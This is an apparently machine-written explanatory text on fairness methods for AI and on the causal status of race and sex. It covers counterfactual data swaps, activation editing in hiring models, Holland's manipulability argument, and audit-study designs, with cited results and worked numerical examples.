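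### Swaps that take account of context

Newer methods use a large language model to choose the replacement words or rewrite the sentence. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, compared this approach with ordinary word lists on news, web pages and Wikipedia. Their program skips sentences that seem political or historical, usually uses a language model to pick the new word, and then uses a language model to check the result for grammatical and factual errors. One person judged 100 sentences for each attribute. In the table, a decision is correct if the method made a good swap or rightly left the sentence unchanged.

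| Attribute | Correct with word lists | Correct with context checks | Reduction in imbalance with word lists | Reduction in imbalance with context checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 44% | 63% |
| Age | 23% | 78% | 85% | 6% |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 47% | 7% |

For age and religion, the checks improved quality mainly by rejecting most swaps, so the imbalance barely changed. Görge and colleagues suggest that this is because writers usually mention someone's age or religion only when it matters to the topic, whereas English sentences include "he" or "she" whether or not gender is relevant. For example, changing one word in a sentence about a rabbi's sermon does not produce a sensible sentence about an imam.

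Training on swapped sentences can also make a model worse at language. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*. They had a language model expand each swapped sentence with natural-sounding context, then discarded the 30 percent that were most ambiguous to the smaller model being trained. In the table below, the language score is how often a model prefers a meaningful completion to a meaningless one. The stereotype score is how often it prefers a stereotyped completion to one that contradicts the stereotype, and 50 is ideal.

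| Training | BERT, language | BERT, stereotype | GPT-2, language | GPT-2, stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 79.9 | 60.0 | 77.5 | 63.2 |
| Plain swaps | 68.4 | 58.6 | 69.6 | 57.3 |
| Swaps with added context | 78.7 | 57.8 | 75.3 | 56.1 |

Adding context recovered most of the lost language ability and reduced stereotyping slightly further. But the expanded copy differs from the original in more than gender, so the two are no longer a matched pair. BERT and GPT-2 are small models from 2018 and 2019, so the results may not hold for the much larger ones companies use today.

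### When the copy needs a different answer

All these methods assume that the correct output stays the same after a swap, which isn't true for some tasks. For example, a model might learn whether to order a pregnancy test from 500 medical notes about women and 500 about men. Doctors ordered the test for 200 of the women and none of the men. If an engineer adds a swapped copy of every note and keeps the doctors' decisions, the data contain 1,000 notes about women and 1,000 about men, with 200 tests in each group. The testing rate falls from 40 to 20 percent for women and rises from zero to 20 percent for men. The model might still use other clues in the notes, but the patient's sex no longer helps it, although it should. The same would happen with prostate cancer or any other disease that depends on anatomy.

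The problem is less obvious with hate speech. Qian and colleagues warn that a hateful comment about women might no longer count as hateful once it is changed to be about men, because some definitions cover only attacks on minority groups. Whether the engineer should keep the label depends on which definition they accept.

A swap can also make a true statement false. In PANDA, a passage about Queen Victoria's dislike of living with her mother becomes one about a King Victor, who never existed. Qian and colleagues accept this for general training, since a fictional king may still weaken a stereotype. They advise against it for tasks such as detecting misinformation, where the facts matter.

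Other swaps produce sentences that seem biologically impossible, such as one about a man giving birth. Filtering out every such sentence would also remove some that are true of transgender people. Partly for this reason, when some of the crowdworkers asked what to do about body parts, Qian and colleagues kept those examples and left the body parts unchanged.

Most of the methods treat gender as binary. PANDA includes a category for people who are non-binary or whose gender is unspecified, but its edited sentences for that category usually use "they", which may also refer to several people. Its racial categories come from the US census, which classifies people of Arab descent as white. With more than two groups, someone also has to choose the new group for each sentence.

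### Whether better scores mean fairer decisions

Extra training can change a model's bias scores even when the text contains no swaps. To separate this effect from that of the swaps, Görge and colleagues trained some copies of each model on similar text without swaps. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. Accuracy is the model's score on a test of common-sense sentence completion. The last two columns give the share of gendered words that were male in the model's completions of prompts such as "The nurse is a".

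| Version of the model | Accuracy | Male words, jobs stereotyped as male | Male words, jobs stereotyped as female |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 60.0% | 79% | 29% |
| Original text | 53.6% | 80% | 40% |
| Word-list swaps | 54.0% | 36% | 15% |
| Swaps with context checks | 54.6% | 53% | 26% |

The extra training rather than the swapping accounts for the loss of accuracy and for much of the apparent improvement on standard bias tests. On one test, based on Reddit comments, a score of zero means no bias. The model's score moved from −4.75 to −1.16 after extra training on the original text, and to only −1.41 or −1.55 after training on swapped text. A researcher who compared the model trained on swapped text only with the model before the extra training would have wrongly credited the swaps with the improvement.

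The changed data had a real effect on responses to the job prompts, since training on the original text barely changed the results for male-stereotyped jobs. Görge and colleagues also removed strongly stereotyped sentences from the swapped datasets, so some of the effect may come from that removal.

None of these tests measures a model's decisions about people. Görge and colleagues cite earlier research in which reducing bias in word representations did not reliably reduce bias in the programs that used them. Parihar and colleagues came closer by training models to identify people's occupations from their biographies and comparing the models' accuracy for men and women. Swaps with added context did no better than plain swaps on this measure, although they scored better on the stereotype test.

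### Training a model to treat pairs alike

Augmentation influences a model's outputs only through the labels on the swapped copies. Another method penalises the model directly whenever its outputs for an example and its swapped copy differ. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, used this method to train programs that detect toxic comments. Such programs had tended to classify "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless.

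Training normally minimises the error on the labelled examples. Garg and colleagues added a second term:

total loss = error on labels + λ × |g(x) − g(x′)|

In this formula, g(x) is the model's score for a comment before the model converts it into a probability, x′ is the comment with the identity term swapped, and λ sets the weight given to the difference between the two scores. If the scores are 2 and −1 and λ is 0.5, the penalty is 1.5. The penalty is zero when the scores are equal, while the first term keeps the model from giving every comment the same score. The method made the scores for original and swapped comments more alike without reducing the models' overall performance.

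The swapped copy needs no label of its own, but the method still assumes that both versions deserve the same score. That assumption is wrong for an insult that works only against one group, so Garg and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments.

A program can also enforce equal treatment after training. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) describes a method that swaps the gendered words in each incoming sentence, computes numerical representations of both versions, and passes their average to the next stage. If the swap is reversible, the average is the same whichever version arrived. This requires no retraining, but the system has to process every sentence twice.

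### Altered and generated faces

Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2021) applied the same idea to photographs in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*. They used an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face, and searched for pairs of lists whose images had the same target attribute, such as a smile, but differed in a protected attribute. Adding these images to the training data made the protected attribute less useful for predicting the target.

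A generator learns from real photographs, so changing a face from male to female may also lengthen the hair or add make-up. A classifier trained on such pairs of faces learns to ignore whatever the generator changed, which may include more than gender or leave out part of it. *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms* (Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) tested programs that classify faces by gender, and used human ratings of the generated faces to account for these side effects. An ordinary comparison of photographs suggested bias by gender and skin colour, while the controlled images suggested bias by gender, hair length, age and facial hair.

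### Editing the model instead of the text

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed how a model represents race and gender while it runs, without altering the training data or the résumés. As a language model reads, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, and that moving the activations along that direction makes the concept more or less present.

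The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on invented scenarios that mention people of each group, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction for race or gender. The researchers also rescale each number by how much it normally varies.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real application, move every activation to the midpoint.

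If v is an activation, u the direction with length 1, and b the midpoint, the edited activation for one attribute is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u measures how far v lies along the direction. Suppose that this is 4 on average for white applicants and 2 for Black applicants. The midpoint is 3, so an activation at 3.8 moves back by 0.8 and one at 1.5 moves forward by 1.5. Everything the model represents in other directions stays the same.

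Karvonen and Marks first showed that a simpler remedy, instructing models not to discriminate, fails when tests include company details. The instructions nearly eliminated racial gaps in basic tests. With the same instructions, adding a real company's name, location and description of its culture produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female applicants. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

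In four models with publicly downloadable weights, editing the activations reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all cases. On a broad knowledge test, two models lost less than half a point, and the other two lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

The edit also worked when the résumé gave no name. Karvonen and Marks instead listed membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Models favoured the applicants from the Black universities, and the edit largely removed this preference, even though the researchers had found the direction using other cues. They take this as their best evidence that the models were inferring race rather than just responding to the universities' prestige. But the direction comes from the average difference between groups, so it may include anything else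 the model associates with race, such as class, and the edit could work without isolating race itself.

The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so an employer that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot apply it. The study covered only Black and white applicants, and only men and women. The edit also changes how the model processes an applicant's file without changing the file's contents. If discrimination at school lowered an applicant's grades, the grades stay lower, so the edited model may still violate counterfactual fairness.

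### Whether correction can overshoot

Correcting a bias can reverse it, as happened in the earliest experiments. When Lu and colleagues combined swapped data with a step that removed gender from word representations after training, one program went from favoring men by an average of 2.7 points to favoring women by an average of 2.0. Its accuracy also fell by 3 points.

Görge and colleagues' word-list method probably reversed the gender imbalance in the training text. The original text had 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones, so changing about 178,000 male words to female ones would have equalised them. The method made such changes in almost 190,000 sentences, some of which contained several male words. The researchers' measure of imbalance still improved, from 0.216 to 0.121, because it shows only the distance from equality, not the direction. The model trained on this text used mostly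 female words even for jobs stereotyped as male. The version with context checks aimed for an even split, and the model trained on its text came much closer to one for those jobs. However, that model still used more female words for jobs stereotyped as female than the model trained on the original text did. One-sided swaps don't correct this, because they add women to sentences about engineers but don't add men to sentences about nurses.

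Training only on sentences that contradict stereotypes carries a similar risk. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this approach as a comparison for their own method in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*. The training moved Llama 3 8B's gender score on CrowS-Pairs from 60 to 40, past the neutral score of 50. On StereoSet, however, the trained model still chose the gender stereotype 69 percent of the time. Whether the training appears to have overcorrected or barely worked therefore depends on the test.

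Liu and colleagues' own method trains a model to forget stereotyped sentences and retain ones that contradict them. If the score for one kind of bias drops below 50 during training, the method swaps which set it forgets and which it retains. Llama 3 8B ended at 51.7 on StereoSet, as expected, because the method trained on StereoSet sentences and used that score to decide when to swap. The model's scores on CrowS-Pairs, between 49.6 and 52.4 for gender, race and religion, are better evidence that the method avoided overshooting.

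To show that a correction overshot, a researcher needs the direction of the gap between groups before and after the correction, with margins of error. The gap is best measured in the decisions the model will make in use, on matched pairs. The researcher also needs a copy of the model that had the same training without the swapped examples. Several recent models favor Black and female applicants, but without such a copy, this does not show that bias correction went too far.

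Training on swapped examples can also teach a model to ignore an attribute that should matter, and the model would still pass a test for equal treatment. Detecting this error requires pairs whose correct answers differ, such as a man and a woman with the same abdominal pain, of whom only the woman might need a pregnancy test.

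## The objection that race and sex cannot be manipulated

Counterfactual fairness depends on what would have happened to a person if she had belonged to another group. On Holland's account of causation, that question has no answer when the group is a race or a sex. He and Rubin summarized the account as "no causation without manipulation", and Holland thought that nobody could manipulate a person's race or sex, even in principle.

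### Holland's argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A cause must be something that could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment.
2. A person's race or sex could not be a treatment in any experiment.
3. Therefore, neither race nor sex is a cause.

Holland illustrated the idea with three explanations of why a student did well in an exam. Coaching from her teacher can be a cause, because the teacher could have withheld it. Studying is a less clear case. An experimenter could stop her from studying, but that would be something done to her and not a choice she made. The third explanation is that she did well because she is a woman, which is an attribute. Holland thought this could only mean that women did better than men. He wrote that an attribute can change only if the unit changes and is no longer the same unit.

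*Is race a cause?* (Marcellesi, 2013) spells out how Holland gets from the claim that a person could not have been of another race to the conclusion that race is not a cause. In Holland's framework, the effect of race on one person is the difference between two potential outcomes, one for each race. If a Black worker could not have been white, there is no fact about what she would have earned as a white worker, so the difference is undefined. Holland also needs to assume that every cause has an effect defined this way.

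Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, argued that researchers should not ignore race, because it can change the effects of other causes. Suppose a coaching course raises Black students' scores by 12 points and white students' scores by 5. The course is the cause, and its effect differs by race. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) also accepted that researchers cannot directly manipulate race or assign it at random, so they must find another way to connect experiments to claims about discrimination.

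### Four senses of "cannot"

The second premise could mean that changing someone's race or sex is impossible in practice, that it would break a law of nature, that the idea contradicts itself, or that the result would be a different person.

Holland's argument requires that race and sex be impossible to manipulate in principle, not just in practice. He included the words "in principle" to allow for experiments that nobody could or should carry out. Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, reads him as also allowing manipulations that are ruled out for physical reasons.

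Marcellesi describes an experiment that seems to break no law of nature. Suppose a person's race depends on some mixture of biology and environment. Thirty days after conception, experimenters randomly assign both factors to a group of embryos by editing their genes and swapping the embryos between mothers. The experiment would be immoral and is presumably beyond current technology, but Holland's rule does not exclude it for either reason.

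Whether the idea contradicts itself depends on what race is. Marcellesi concedes that his experiment would not change anyone's race if race is determined by ancestry, because each embryo would keep its biological parents. Race could change more easily if it is a social position. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* (2022) argues that, on a broad range of views that treat race as socially constructed, one can coherently ask what would have happened if a person's race had been different.

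By American custom, for example, a white person is supposed to have only white ancestors, while a Black person may have some white ancestors. A woman with one Black great-grandparent might count as Black under that rule and as white under another, though her ancestors and body would be the same. But changing the rule would change the race of many other people too.

### Whether it would still be the same person

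In *But Would That Still Be Me?*, Appiah (1990) discusses a theory that a person's origins are essential to who they are. On this view, Appiah could not have come from a different sperm and egg. His parents could have had a daughter instead of him, but she would have been someone else. If biological sex is defined by chromosomes, it follows that he could not have been born a girl.

A man could still have been raised as a girl. Appiah describes boys who lost the penis in a botched circumcision, and whose doctors then operated further and advised the parents to raise them as girls. Such a child has the same origins, and is therefore the same person, but lives with a different social gender. So even on the strictest view of origins, the question of what would have happened to someone with a different social gender has an answer.

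Appiah calls this metaphysical identity and contrasts it with ethical identity, which depends on how central a characteristic is to someone's sense of who they are. He says a sex change would make him a different ethical person, although someone who had always felt they belonged to the other sex might say it revealed who they really were. He thinks most people would answer differently about race. If surgeons changed an African American woman's skin, hair and features, almost everyone would think she was still herself, because people ordinarily think her racial identity depends on descent and her appearance is only a sign of it.

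Whether a counterfactual question has an answer does not depend on ethical identity. Someone may feel that a religious conversion would make them a different person, but an employer could still treat them differently before and after it. Holland's argument relies on metaphysical identity, and whether the same person could have been of another race in that sense depends on what race is. If race is a matter of descent and a person's origins are essential to them, nobody could have been of another race, because changing their ancestors would replace them with someone else. Marcellesi's embryos remain the same individuals because they keep their parents, but on this view they also keep their race. If race depends on how a society classifies and treats people, the same person could have been of another race.

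### The rejected pregnant applicant

*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) uses the example of a pregnant woman whose job application is rejected to show how unclear a counterfactual about sex can be. Asking whether the employer would have hired her as a man could mean imagining someone born male, a woman whom the employer takes for a man, or a pregnant man.

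The choice can determine whether the employer appears to discriminate. Suppose this employer hires any qualified applicant who isn't pregnant and rejects everyone who is.

| Imagined applicant | Decision | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Born male, with the life that followed | Hire, if he is still qualified | He may be a different person with a different career |
| The same woman, taken for a man | Hire, if the employer then assumes there is no pregnancy | Her file or appearance may reveal the pregnancy |
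| A man who is pregnant | Reject | Some definitions of "man" rule this out |

Neither practical nor physical impossibility explains the disagreement between the rows. The first row raises the problem of identity, at least if a person's origins are essential. Even without that theory, a man who had lived a different life from birth might never have trained for this job or applied for it. Kilbertus warns that comparing such different people undermines the purpose of counterfactual fairness, which was to compare an individual with another version of herself.

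The third row is self-contradictory only if men, by definition, cannot be pregnant. Many people reject that definition because some transgender men become pregnant. Even so, a test that changes "woman" to "man" on the form but keeps the pregnancy would find no discrimination, although the employer's rule excludes almost no men.

The example shows that "if she had been a man" is incomplete until someone specifies the change, not that a counterfactual about sex is meaningless. Auditors who report a result without specifying the change have not said what they tested.

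### Causes that nobody can manipulate

Other critics reject Holland's first premise. The moon's gravity causes tides, although no experimenter can switch it off. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) cites this example from Pearl. For Pearl, an intervention can be any process, real or imagined, that fixes a variable's value in a causal model, whether or not a human carries it out.

In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) treats a variable as a cause if other variables respond to it, so sex is a cause because hormone levels and height respond to it. He was replying to the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman, who had argued that obesity has no well-defined effect on mortality because losing weight through exercise may change a person's risk of death differently from losing the same weight through diet. They wanted researchers to study diet and exercise instead.

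Pearl answers that the effect of a condition is distinct from the effect of whatever causes it. He imagines "Lady Nature" changing only the amount of fat in the body, then letting the organs respond as they normally would. Physicists reason the same way about air pressure. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of air in it, but the pressure still affects how bumpy the ride is.

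The economist James Heckman has similarly accused Holland of confusing the definition of an effect with the difficulty of estimating it. In *Fairness through Causal Awareness* (2019), Madras, Creager and colleagues also accept that an attribute nobody can change may have effects. They cite Marini and Singer, who argue that a theory of causes should include people's internal attributes as well as the experiences others impose on them.

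Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour likewise hold that race and sex are causes. *Gender disparities in rehospitalisations after coronary artery bypass grafting* (2024), a study of heart patients, takes a similar position. On this view, a causal claim can rest on a systematic dependence between variables even when an intervention is infeasible or awkward to imagine. If an employer's decisions depend systematically on applicants' sex, it makes sense to call sex a cause of those decisions. However, the dependence has to be more than a correlation like the one between race and age in Broward County.

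These replies defeat the claim that a cause must be something people can manipulate, but they are less successful against the demand to specify the change. Lady Nature can set the pressure in a tyre because physicists can define pressure without mentioning how anyone changes it. There is no comparable agreement about race. Kilbertus notes that researchers can treat "smoker" as a variable because they agree well enough on what the word refers to, and that such agreement is a serious concern for race and gender. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) similarly describes the effect of race itself as less well defined than the effect of changing a name on a résumé. Pearl's intervention also assumes modularity, meaning that race can change while the other mechanisms stay the same, and other critics reject this assumption.

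### Explaining discrimination

Marcellesi disputes two parts of the argument. He first rejects the assumption that every cause must have a well-defined effect on each individual. Holland denied that a pupil's performance in primary school could cause her choice of secondary school, because it is hard to imagine performance as a treatment. Yet a pupil's marks can determine which schools admit her. Marcellesi concludes that Holland's framework cannot handle some genuine causes. He also points out that social scientists have methods of causal inference that don't define effects through counterfactuals.

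Marcellesi also rejects the claim that a person's race could not have been different. Holland inferred this from the supposed impossibility of an experiment, but something can be possible even if no possible experiment would bring it about. The framework requires an alternative state for each person but does not specify how they might reach it. Marcellesi therefore proposes replacing the motto with "No causation without counterfactual states".

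This is a persuasive criticism of Holland's inference, but it doesn't establish that the alternative state exists. Someone who believes that race is a matter of descent, and that a person could not have had different origins, has a reason to deny that the state exists that doesn't depend on experiments.

Marcellesi argues that racial discrimination cannot be explained unless race is a cause. He imagines a society with two races, A and B, and a single employer. The workers are identical in everything else that affects wages, but the employer believes that the work of As is worth 30 percent less and pays them accordingly. The obvious explanation is that an A earns less because of her race and the employer's belief, but under Holland's theory her race cannot be part of the cause.

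The main alternative is that the employer's perception of race is the cause. Marcellesi finds this arbitrary, since an employer also has to perceive a worker's experience, yet nobody concludes that experience itself has no effect on pay. He adds that something must produce the perception. If skin colour produces it, and skin colour is not the same as race, the employer seems to be discriminating by skin colour instead.

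Holland has another answer, based on his view of how race matters. Suppose that Bs earn 100 and As earn 70. Removing the employer's belief would raise As' pay to 100 and leave Bs' pay unchanged. The belief is a cause that someone could manipulate, and race determines whom it harms. This explains the wage gap without treating race as a cause in Holland's sense.

The answer preserves Holland's theory, but he would have to interpret common statements about discrimination as being about the employer's beliefs or policies, with race identifying the victims. Mossé and colleagues observe that people ordinarily understand direct discrimination as worse treatment that someone's race caused. The National Research Council's panel defined racial discrimination partly as differential treatment "on the basis of race". Marcellesi has not shown that Holland cannot reinterpret such statements, but he has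 shown that Holland's restriction departs from the way people usually explain discrimination.

### Withholding judgment

A more cautious position is that race may be a cause, but researchers do not know enough to say so. This agnosticism concerns the evidence, not what race is. Its defenders argue that it is reasonable to withhold judgment about a causal claim when many unmeasured factors could explain the observed relationship, and that this is always the case for claims about the effects of race.

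One reason is a failure of positivity, the requirement that comparable people exist in every group. If A is race and X is the set of characteristics on which a researcher wants to match people, positivity requires

P(A = a | X = x) > 0

for every race a and every combination of characteristics x in the population under study. In an invented town, a researcher uses a lender's records to compare Black and white applicants with similar incomes.

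| Income | White applicants | Share refused | Black applicants | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 300 | 20% | 200 | 30% |
| Higher | 700 | 5% | 0 | unknown |

Among people with lower incomes, the gap is 10 percentage points. Among those with higher incomes, there are no Black applicants to compare with the white applicants. The average gap across all 1,200 people would be 4.2 points if the lender would have refused 5 percent of higher-income Black applicants, and 15.8 points if it would have refused 25 percent. A statistical model will still produce a figure, but only by assuming a refusal rate for this missing group.

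Some gaps in the data come from small samples, and more records would fill them. Other gaps exist because a society sorts people by race, and the more thorough the sorting, the harder it is to learn the effects of race from that society's records. Slavery in the American South, for example, kept enslaved people out of privileged positions, so no amount of data would have supplied the missing comparison.

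One objection is that income comes after race and partly results from it, so a researcher who wants the total effect of race should not match on income. Matching on age and sex instead would usually leave people of every race in each category. The agnostic replies that wealth and neighbourhood also help to create and maintain racial categories, so they come before race as well as after it. This reply depends on a particular theory of race. Without that theory, the failure in the example prevents an estimate of the gap between people with equal incomes, but not necessarily of the total effect.

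The other reason for agnosticism is that race may combine several things with different effects. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a single risk factor for heart disease, but one component raises the risk and another is associated with lower risk, so a person's total doesn't determine their risk. Similarly, "Black" covers both recent Nigerian immigrants, some of whom benefited from immigration rules that favour the highly educated, and descendants of people enslaved in the United States. The average effect of being Black on income could hide large differences between these groups.

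Unmeasured factors do not always justify permanent doubt. As Holland recounts, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that genes might explain the association between smoking and lung cancer. Other researchers pointed out that cancer rates rose with the amount people smoked and were lower among people who had stopped. Researchers can't make those comparisons for race as a whole, because people don't have more or less of it or stop having it. But they can often vary one thing associated with race.

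Agnosticism is also a much weaker objection to experiments than to studies of existing records. In a correspondence audit, the researcher can write an application from a highly paid professional and assign it a Black-sounding or white-sounding name by tossing a coin. The audit can therefore include both kinds of applicant at every income level, whatever the makeup of the town's population. It can establish the effect of the name even if the total effect of race on people's lives remains unknown.

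### Where the objection still applies

The strength of the objection depends on whose response the researcher is studying. In an audit, the unit of study is an employer or a program, which remains the same when the name on a file changes. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) explains that many studies of discrimination now define the effect of race in this way, in terms of a decision-maker who could meet either of two people of different races. Holland's argument does not undermine the finding that a name changed a decision, but it leaves open whether the effect of the name is an effect of race.

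Counterfactual fairness is more vulnerable to this objection because it concerns the particular person who receives the decision. The earlier admissions example gave the imagined applicant the real applicant's unexplained points, which reflect things like preparation and sleep. If the imagined applicant has different parents and is therefore someone else, there is no obvious reason why her preparation or sleep should be the same.

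A defender of the counterfactual test can give up the claim that the actual and counterfactual applicants are the same person. The test would then require the decision rule to treat the actual applicant as it would treat a possible applicant from the other group with the same background factors. The equations and calculations would not change, and this version works even if nobody could have been of another race. But it no longer supports the claim that the office would have admitted her if her race had been different. It only compares her with someone else, and the defender must explain why that person is the right comparison.

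## Perceptions, components and signals as substitutes for race

An audit can show that a different name would have changed an employer's decision, but it doesn't change anyone's race. Researchers have proposed several ways to connect the effect of a name to race, and these can lead to different conclusions about the same employers.

Suppose an applicant named Jamal has a degree from Howard, a historically Black university in Washington. An auditor can change his name to Greg, change Howard to Georgetown, a mostly white university in the same city, or do both. Suppose also that employers value the two degrees equally and have no preference between the names themselves, but call back 12 percent of the applicants they believe are white and 8 percent of those they believe are Black.

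| Résumé | Employers who believe the applicant is Black | Callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jamal, Howard | 100% | 8.0% |
| Greg, Howard | 75% | 9.0% |
| Jamal, Georgetown | 85% | 8.6% |
| Greg, Georgetown | 5% | 11.8% |

Changing only the name on Jamal's résumé raises the callback rate by 1 percentage point, because three-quarters of employers still infer from his Howard degree that he is Black.

### The employer's perception

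Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed that researchers study perceptions of traits such as race instead of the traits themselves. The treatment is then the employer's belief about the applicant's race, and its average effect is

E[Y(b, x) − Y(w, x)].

Y(b, x) is the decision an employer would make if it believed an applicant with characteristics x was Black, and Y(w, x) is the decision it would make if it believed the same applicant was white. E is the average over all decisions in the study. For Jamal, x includes the Howard degree, and the effect is 8 − 12, or −4 percentage points.

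The treatment is the employer's belief about the applicant's race, and changing the name doesn't always change that belief. Some employers won't notice the name Greg, and others will still conclude from the Howard degree that the applicant is Black. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, calls the difference in perceived race between two applicants the racial "first stage", and argues that researchers need to measure it. Changing Jamal to Greg on the Howard résumé changes the beliefs of only 25 percent of employers. Dividing the 1-point effect of the name by 0.25 gives the 4-point effect of the belief. On the Georgetown résumé, the name changes the beliefs of 80 percent of employers and has a 3.2-point effect, so the effect of the belief is again 4 points (3.2/0.80).

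The division works only if the name affects callbacks solely through perceived race. If employers also disliked unfamiliar names, that dislike would add to the name's effect, and dividing by 0.25 would make the error four times as large.

In Greiner and Rubin's account, the treatment occurs when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race. Facts already settled by then, such as Jamal's degree, can be held fixed, but later facts may result from that perception. If the employer saw Jamal's name and then gave him a low interview mark, comparing him only with white applicants who got the same mark could hide discrimination in the marking. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, says that entire lawsuits sometimes depend on this distinction between earlier and later facts.

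Greiner limits the approach to specific decision-makers, such as a firm or the jury in a death penalty case. He thinks it fails for a group like "all employers in the United States", because there is no single moment of perception and the counterfactuals are too hard to imagine. This limit rules out estimating the effect of a candidate's race on an election, for example. It is less of a problem for a correspondence audit, because each application goes to a particular employer and the researcher averages the separate effects.

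### Race as a bundle

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) divide race into elements, some of which can change, and describe two kinds of study that this makes possible. One exposes people to a racial cue and measures their response. The other compares people of the same race who differ in one element, such as skin tone. In lecture slides, Wasow and Sen (2025) report that in Haiti, where most people identify as Black, skin tone explains more economic variation than racial categories do, while the categories matter more in Guatemala.

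According to the slides, the best elements to study are ones that partly make up race, correlate closely with it and can change. Surnames, for example, can correlate closely with race. About 90 percent of Americans named Washington are Black, and 98 percent of those named Yoder are white.

On this account, the two elements to test in Jamal's résumé are his name and his university. Changing only the name raises the callback rate by 1 point, and changing only the university raises it by 0.6 points. Changing both raises it by 3.8 points, far more than the sum of the two, because either cue alone reveals his race to most employers. A researcher who tested one element at a time would therefore greatly underestimate how much employers discriminate.

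### Equalising other characteristics

Many studies of racial inequality use survey data instead of experiments. A typical one fits an equation such as

Y = α + βA + γX + error,

where Y is an outcome such as income, A is race and X is another characteristic, such as education. Researchers often call β the effect of race. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, offer a reading that doesn't require anyone's race to change. Under certain assumptions, β is the racial gap that would remain if X had the same distribution in every racial group. They wrote in their *Rejoinder* (2014) that they wanted a causal interpretation without imagining interventions that alter race itself.

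Suppose every white applicant in the example is named Greg and went to Georgetown. Every Black applicant is named Jamal, and half went to Georgetown and half to the other university. Employers call back 11.8 percent of the white applicants and 8.3 percent of the Black applicants, a gap of 3.5 percentage points. If all the Black applicants had gone to Georgetown, the gap would have been 3.2 points, only 0.3 points smaller.

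A policymaker can use this result to decide whether to intervene in university admissions or in hiring. But it doesn't show how employers would have treated Jamal if they had thought he was white, or that discrimination caused the remaining gap. Discrimination explains the remaining gap in the example only because the groups don't differ in any other way that matters to employers, and real groups often do.

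VanderWeele and Robinson also discuss a stronger reading, in which β is the joint effect of a person's physical appearance, their parents' appearance, their genetic background and their cultural context. This reading requires that all four could change, at least hypothetically, and that researchers could account for everything else that influences both these factors and the outcome.

### Names as signals

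Philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2023) argues in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that an audit tests the effect of race by changing a signal of it. Weinberger uses three variables: a category C, such as race; a signal S, such as a name; and an outcome Y, such as a callback. Outside the experiment, the signal reliably tracks the category. The experimenter sets the signal to the value it would have if the category were different, then observes the outcome.

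He compares this to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The painting remains authentic, but the test is informative because paintings listed as forgeries outside the experiment normally are forgeries.

The idea also applies to studies that don't change names. In 2006, Grogger and Ridgeway compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. If darkness blocks this signal, a larger disparity by day would suggest that race affects whom officers stop.

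Weinberger thinks the perception account requires details that an audit doesn't need, such as how many people were on the hiring committee and when each noticed the applicant's race. In an earlier version, *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* (2021), he also asked what it would mean to manipulate a mental state. The objection about committees is weak, because Greiner allows the decision-maker to be an institution. Weinberger's argument against replacing race with perceived race throughout a causal model is better. If discrimination at school kept Jamal from earning a qualification, this employer's perception of him cannot explain why he lacks it. However, a researcher studying only the employer's decision doesn't have to explain the missing qualification.

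Weinberger objects to the bundle account because, he argues, a name works as a proxy for race rather than a part of it. An auditor changes Jamal to Greg and not to Tyrone because the new name has to suggest a different race. Calling the name a part of race doesn't explain this choice. Sen and Wasow can reply that they require an element to correlate with race, but then the name is useful because of the information it carries, as Weinberger claims.

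Weinberger says that an audit fails if the employer can still infer the applicant's race from the university after the auditor changes the name. In the example, the auditor should therefore change both the name and the university. The table shows how much the choice of test matters.

| What changes | Result |
|---|---|
| The employer's belief about Jamal's race | 4.0-point effect |
| His name | 1.0-point effect |
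| His university | 0.6-point effect |
| The universities of Black applicants as a group | 3.2-point gap remains |
| Both signals of race on his résumé | 3.8-point effect |

Changing both signals recovers slightly less than the full effect of the belief, because 5 percent of employers still think that Greg from Georgetown is Black.

But a Howard degree is a qualification as well as a signal of race. Replacing Howard with a more prestigious university would mix the effects of race and prestige, so the auditor needs a substitute degree of equal value. Weinberger acknowledges that a tester who leaves a qualification unchanged relies on the moral assumption that an employer who takes it into account isn't discriminating.

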